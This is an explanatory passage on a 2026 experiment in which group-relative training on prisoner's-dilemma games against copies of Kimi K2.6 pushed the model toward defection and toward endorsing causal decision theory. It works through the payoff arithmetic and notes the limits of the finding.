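A 2026 experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed that training can also change which theory a model favours. Kimi was one of the models that always cooperated when told that an opponent was 100 percent similar. The researchers had it play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against other runs of itself, with identical weights and prompts. In one game, two stallholders each decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. In another, each player writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. The prompts never used words such as "prisoner" or "defect", but Kimi reliably recognised the dilemma.

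In the basic version, each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers and graded each by its average score against the other 15. The training then made answers more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it.

Suppose a fraction *p* of a large group cooperates. Then the average scores are

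cooperators: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

defectors: *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 2*p*

whole group: *p*.

If 90 percent cooperate, cooperators average 0.8, defectors average 1.8 and the group averages 0.9. Because defectors score more, cooperating becomes less likely, even though cooperation is why the group does well. This happens at every value of *p* between 0 and 1, so the group's average keeps falling until everyone defects and scores 0.

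This training method compares answers the way a causal decision theorist compares acts. It holds the rest of the group fixed and measures how well each answer does against it. An evidential decision theorist would instead compare the total for a group that cooperates with the total for a group that defects, which the training never does. So it rewards defecting among copies whether or not defecting is rational.

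The training also changed Kimi's answers about decision theory. The researchers asked it 1,000 times which theory was correct, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as before. Before the training, most of its other answers favoured functional decision theory or a close relative. When they asked whether cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin was irrational, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before.

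On the benchmark's 130 questions about attitudes, Kimi changed 24 answers from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and changed two the other way. Only three of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas with copies. Others involved predictors or larger groups, and a few were abstract questions about the theories. What Kimi had learned about one kind of game had therefore also changed its answers about quite different problems.

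The experiment shows that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often. The researchers designed the games to make the effect easy to detect, and companies are unlikely to train their models on anything so close to a prisoner's dilemma between copies. In more ordinary tasks with several agents, the pressure towards causal reasoning might be much weaker, and other training might cancel it.

Some of the defections were also correct by evidential standards. With the basic payoffs, a player should cooperate only if it is more than 75 percent confident that the other player will make the same choice. So, as in the urn example with the standard payoffs, a model should defect if it treats every rate of cooperation as equally likely, or if it knows its own rate exactly.

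This training would not change a model that always cooperated, because there would be no defections to reward and every answer would get the group's average score. But in some of the games, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 instead of 2. The best policy for all the copies to share in those games is for each to cooperate independently with probability 9/16. Even copies that followed this policy perfectly would sometimes defect, and the training would reward them for it.
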